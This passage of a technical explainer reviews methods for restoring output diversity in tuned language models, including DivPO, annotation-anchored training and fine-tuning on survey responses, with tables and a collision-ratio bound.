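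Each message takes several runs of the base model and one run of the selector, which has to read and reason about all the candidates. The tests measured how well the messages covered the human range and fitted the conversation, but not whether a reader could tell which speaker each one came from. In principle, a tandem should keep as much of the speaker's voice as the candidates contain, since the selector can't change the wording.

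Kang and colleagues are also exploring a way to make simulated people know less. The selector would estimate the probability that a person with a given background knows some fact and, with that probability, accept an answer that uses the fact. Otherwise, it would have the base model generate another answer without it.

### Rewarding the unusual answer

Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, changes the pairs of answers from which a model learns in preference tuning. In ordinary DPO, developers often pair the answer with the highest score with the one that scores lowest. Lanchantin and colleagues instead create each pair in four steps:

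1. The model writes many answers to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The developer sets a threshold $\rho$, such as 30 per cent of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within that distance of the top form the good pool, and answers within that distance of the bottom form the bad pool.
3. The most unusual answer in the good pool becomes the preferred one.
4. The most common answer in the bad pool becomes the rejected one.

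Training then proceeds as in DPO. An answer counts as unusual if the model gave it a low probability, if its words are rare among the other answers, or if another language model picks it out. With $\rho = 0$, the method is ordinary DPO.

Suppose raters again score fantasy stories 1, schoolchildren's stories 0.8, crime stories 0.5 and memoirs 0, and the model writes all four in the same proportions as people do. With $\rho$ at 30 per cent, the good pool contains fantasy and schoolchildren's stories, and the bad pool only memoirs. Training therefore favours the rarer schoolchildren's stories over the memoirs. This protects variety among high-scoring answers, but it does not protect writers whom raters dislike.

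In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the tuned Llama-3.1-8B to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any answer in the correct format earned the full reward, so they always preferred unusual answers among the valid ones. They drew 10,000 answers from each model and counted the different names, cities and occupations as a share of the valid answers.

| Model | Different first names | Average of names, cities and occupations |
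|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 30% | 24% |
| The same after DPO | 12% | 9% |
| The same after DivPO | 52% | 54% |

The last two rows are for versions that kept drawing new training pairs from the model as it changed. The paper describes DivPO as 45.6 per cent more diverse than DPO, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points between 54.1 and 8.5. DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's.

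The result isn't necessarily more realistic. The DivPO model used about 5,200 different first names for 10,000 people, but in many real populations a few names are very common. Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare the names with a census or any other human reference. Their stated aim is to give all high-scoring answers similar probabilities, so the four kinds of writer would each get 25 per cent if raters liked them equally. DivPO can therefore cause over-dispersion even when it works as intended.

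They also trained the model to list five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30 per cent, the DivPO model's lists contained 74.6 per cent more distinct words than the DPO model's, and their reward was 6.4 per cent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" in 11 of 16 lists, while no word appeared in more than 5 of the DivPO model's lists.

The 74.6 per cent figure applies only to these lists, although the abstract presents it as an increase in story diversity. To get whole stories, the researchers gave the lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each. Stories from the DivPO lists contained only about 15 per cent more distinct words than those from the DPO lists. The experiment therefore changed what the stories were about but not the model that wrote them.

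### Keeping the choice of subject out of fine-tuning

Annotation-anchored training, which Springer and colleagues published in May 2026, tries to prevent the loss during SFT instead of repairing it afterwards. It separates what a text is about from how well the model writes it. In the terms of the mixture formula, with $z$ as the subject,

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z p_{\text{pretrained}}(z \mid \text{prompt})\; p_{\text{tuned}}(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}, z)$$

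The model chooses a subject as it would have done before tuning, then writes about it as a tuned model would.

A separate language model first labels each passage of the pretraining text with short tags for features such as topic, place, action and names. The new model trains on passages with their tags in front, so it learns to predict plausible tags and then a text that fits them. In SFT, each example answer also has tags in front, but the training loss excludes them, so the model learns how to write the answer without learning which subjects the examples favour. When given a request, the model generates tags and then the answer, and the user sees only the answer. In one example, the model produced tags for Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, then wrote a story with him in it.

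Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and measured the entropy of eight features of the models' stories, including genre, location and the main character's name.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

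The paper highlights the 85 per cent, the best of the three results. The extra variety hardly lowered scores on ordinary tests. At the largest size, both kinds of tuned model averaged about 62 per cent on knowledge and reasoning questions, and the anchored one did slightly better at school maths.

The method is expensive because the tags have to be included in pretraining. When the researchers added them only in SFT, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. Developers therefore can't apply the method to an existing model without repeating at least part of its pretraining on annotated text. The model also has to generate the tags each time, since diversity fell sharply when it skipped them.

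Larger models may have more range to recover, since the gap in variety between the released base models and their tuned versions grew with size. Springer and colleagues attribute this to supervised fine-tuning, because a larger model fits the example answers more closely and so also copies their narrow range of subjects. In their own experiments, models that fitted the examples better wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more examples.

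The evidence that SFT alone causes the growing gap is weaker. The released models also had preference tuning, which could have contributed. In the three models that had only SFT, the gap did not grow steadily with size: it was 1.38 in the smallest, 1.83 in the middle one and 1.68 in the largest. But these models cover a much smaller range of sizes, and a trend might appear only in larger models.

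A controlled test supports the explanation. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories, varying either the number of topics (5, 14 or 48) or the number of personas (8, 12 or 23). After ordinary SFT, more varied training stories led to more varied output. With anchoring, the output's variety depended much less on the number of topics and hardly at all on the number of personas.

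The persona test comes closest to restoring different authors, but a language model assigned the persona labels to the stories, and no one tested whether stories with different labels had distinct voices. The tags mostly describe content. The method could probably use tags for the writer's age, mood or first language, but the model's writing style would still come from the example answers. The researchers compared the anchored models with base models rather than people, so the results show that the anchored models kept most of the variety from pretraining, which may not match the variety of any particular population.

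### Training on the people to be simulated

If a model copies the variety of its examples, the simplest remedy is to train it on examples with the right variety. Skobelev and colleagues took the four small tuned models from their survey test and fine-tuned them on real people's answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Each training example gave a demographic group, a question and one respondent's answer. The table shows the median collision ratio before and after training on the full data.

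| Survey | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.28 → 1.01 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.61 → 1.00 |
| American National Election Studies | 2.05 → 0.99 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |
| World Values Survey | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 2.02 → 1.01 |

Training on about 3,000 answers was enough to bring every median ratio within 10 per cent of 1, if training stopped at the best point. Training on fewer answers could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1 on the General Social Survey, but its ratio rose to as much as 2.22 before it came back down.

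Even with a ratio of 1, a model could give the wrong mix of answers, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured the share of its answers that would have to change to match the group's. The median share fell from 32–76 per cent, depending on the model and survey, to 6–11 per cent.

That comparison included people whose answers the models had trained on. Among people left out of training, the median ratios were still between 1.03 and 1.08. The share of misplaced answers was higher, at 19 to 28 per cent, partly because some groups had only five such people, too few to show the group's real mix. The check covers new people but not new questions, which are usually what researchers run a simulation to learn about. Skobelev and colleagues cite an encouraging result from Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records and made its data more realistic on surveys it hadn't trained on.

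The method also worked on programming problems, where two of the models had been too varied at the start. Training on human solutions moved their ratios up towards 1 and the other two models' ratios down.

### Why variety follows accuracy

The ratios approach 1 because of the limit that Skobelev and colleagues prove for the gap between the human distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

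$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The proof uses pairs of answers because $C$ is the probability that a random pair matches. The human and model values of $C$ can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to at most the square root of half the divergence between the distributions of pairs. The divergence for two independent answers is twice that for one, so the factors of two cancel and the bound is the square root of the divergence for one answer.

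For the human shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the tuned model's 64, 27, 8 and 1, the divergence is 0.257. The theorem therefore limits the gap to at most 0.51, while the actual gap is 0.19. The limit is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the model approaches the human distribution. SFT on human answers minimizes the same divergence, so with enough data and a good fit, the model must also match the variety of human answers.

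The theorem guarantees little for long texts, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. In a 300-token story, an average divergence of only 0.0033 per token gives a total of about 1, and the theorem then allows any gap between 0 and 1. It also guarantees the right variety only if the model is trained to match the human distribution, which is not the goal of preference tuning.

With limited data, SFT can err in either direction. Suppose a researcher repeats the fine-tuning many times, each time on a different sample of people. The average collision ratio is then

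$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{V + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p \cdot b}{C(p)}$$

Here $V$ measures how much the fitted probabilities vary between runs, and $b$ is the difference between their average and the human shares. $V$ and $\|b\|^2$ can't be negative, so these terms can only add to mode collapse. The last term can have either sign.

If half the runs gave the four kinds of writer 60, 30, 0 and 10 per cent, and the other half gave 20, 30, 40 and 10, the average would match the human shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 exactly. But the average collision ratio would be 1.27, because small samples gave some kind of writer too large a share in each run. If every run instead started from an even split and got only halfway to the human shares, it would give 32.5, 27.5, 22.5 and 17.5 per cent. The last term would then be negative and outweigh the others, and the ratio would be 0.875, indicating over-dispersion.

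Skobelev and colleagues saw both errors in small networks trained from random weights on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. The networks' output was too varied with the smallest amount of training data and not varied enough with most larger amounts.

This also explains the seemingly conflicting result from Springer and colleagues, who found that more SFT examples reduced variety. More data brought both their models and the survey models closer to their training examples, but their dataset was written for assistants and had a narrower range than the real survey responses.

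### From populations to individual writers

The survey experiments restored the right mix of answers within each group, but they did not test whether each simulated respondent's answers were consistent with one another. A model could match the group's answers on taxes and on public spending separately, yet combine those answers in ways that few people do. The simulated respondents also chose their answers from a list, so the experiments did not measure writing voice.

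According to Kang and colleagues, Naous and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on human conversations to play the user rather than the assistant. They argued that "better assistants yield worse simulators". Their tests included measures of how varied the opening messages were, how fully the messages conveyed what the user wanted, and whether an AI detector classified them as human writing. These cover variety and realism, but not whether a model can stay in character as one particular user.

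Fine-tuning on real messages also has an advantage over rewarding a model for seeming human. Kang and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to satisfy an automated judge became worse at predicting what people wrote. They suggest replacing such a judge with a classifier that compares whole sets of real and simulated messages and keeps learning as the simulator improves. The classifier would then detect a lack of variety in the simulated messages. They have not yet tested this design, which is close to that of a GAN, and GANs were themselves prone to mode collapse.

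Fine-tuning on one author's works does the most to restore distinct authors. In the mixture formula, this fixes $z$, so the model only has to learn how that person writes. A researcher could train a separate copy for each writer and use the copies in the proportions found in the population. With LoRA, each copy needs only a small set of extra weights.

The main obstacle is the shortage of text by some writers. A novelist may have published a million words, but a schoolchild has written only a few pages of homework, and the survey results show that training on a small sample can make a model less varied. A copy trained on a crime writer may also learn the detectives' names better than the style. To check whether a copy has learned style rather than subject matter, researchers could have it write about subjects its author never covered and use classifiers like those of Wang and colleagues to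 test whether the author is still recognizable. They would also need to compare several texts from the same copy with several by the real author, since a copy that wrote the same convincing page every time would pass the classifier test.
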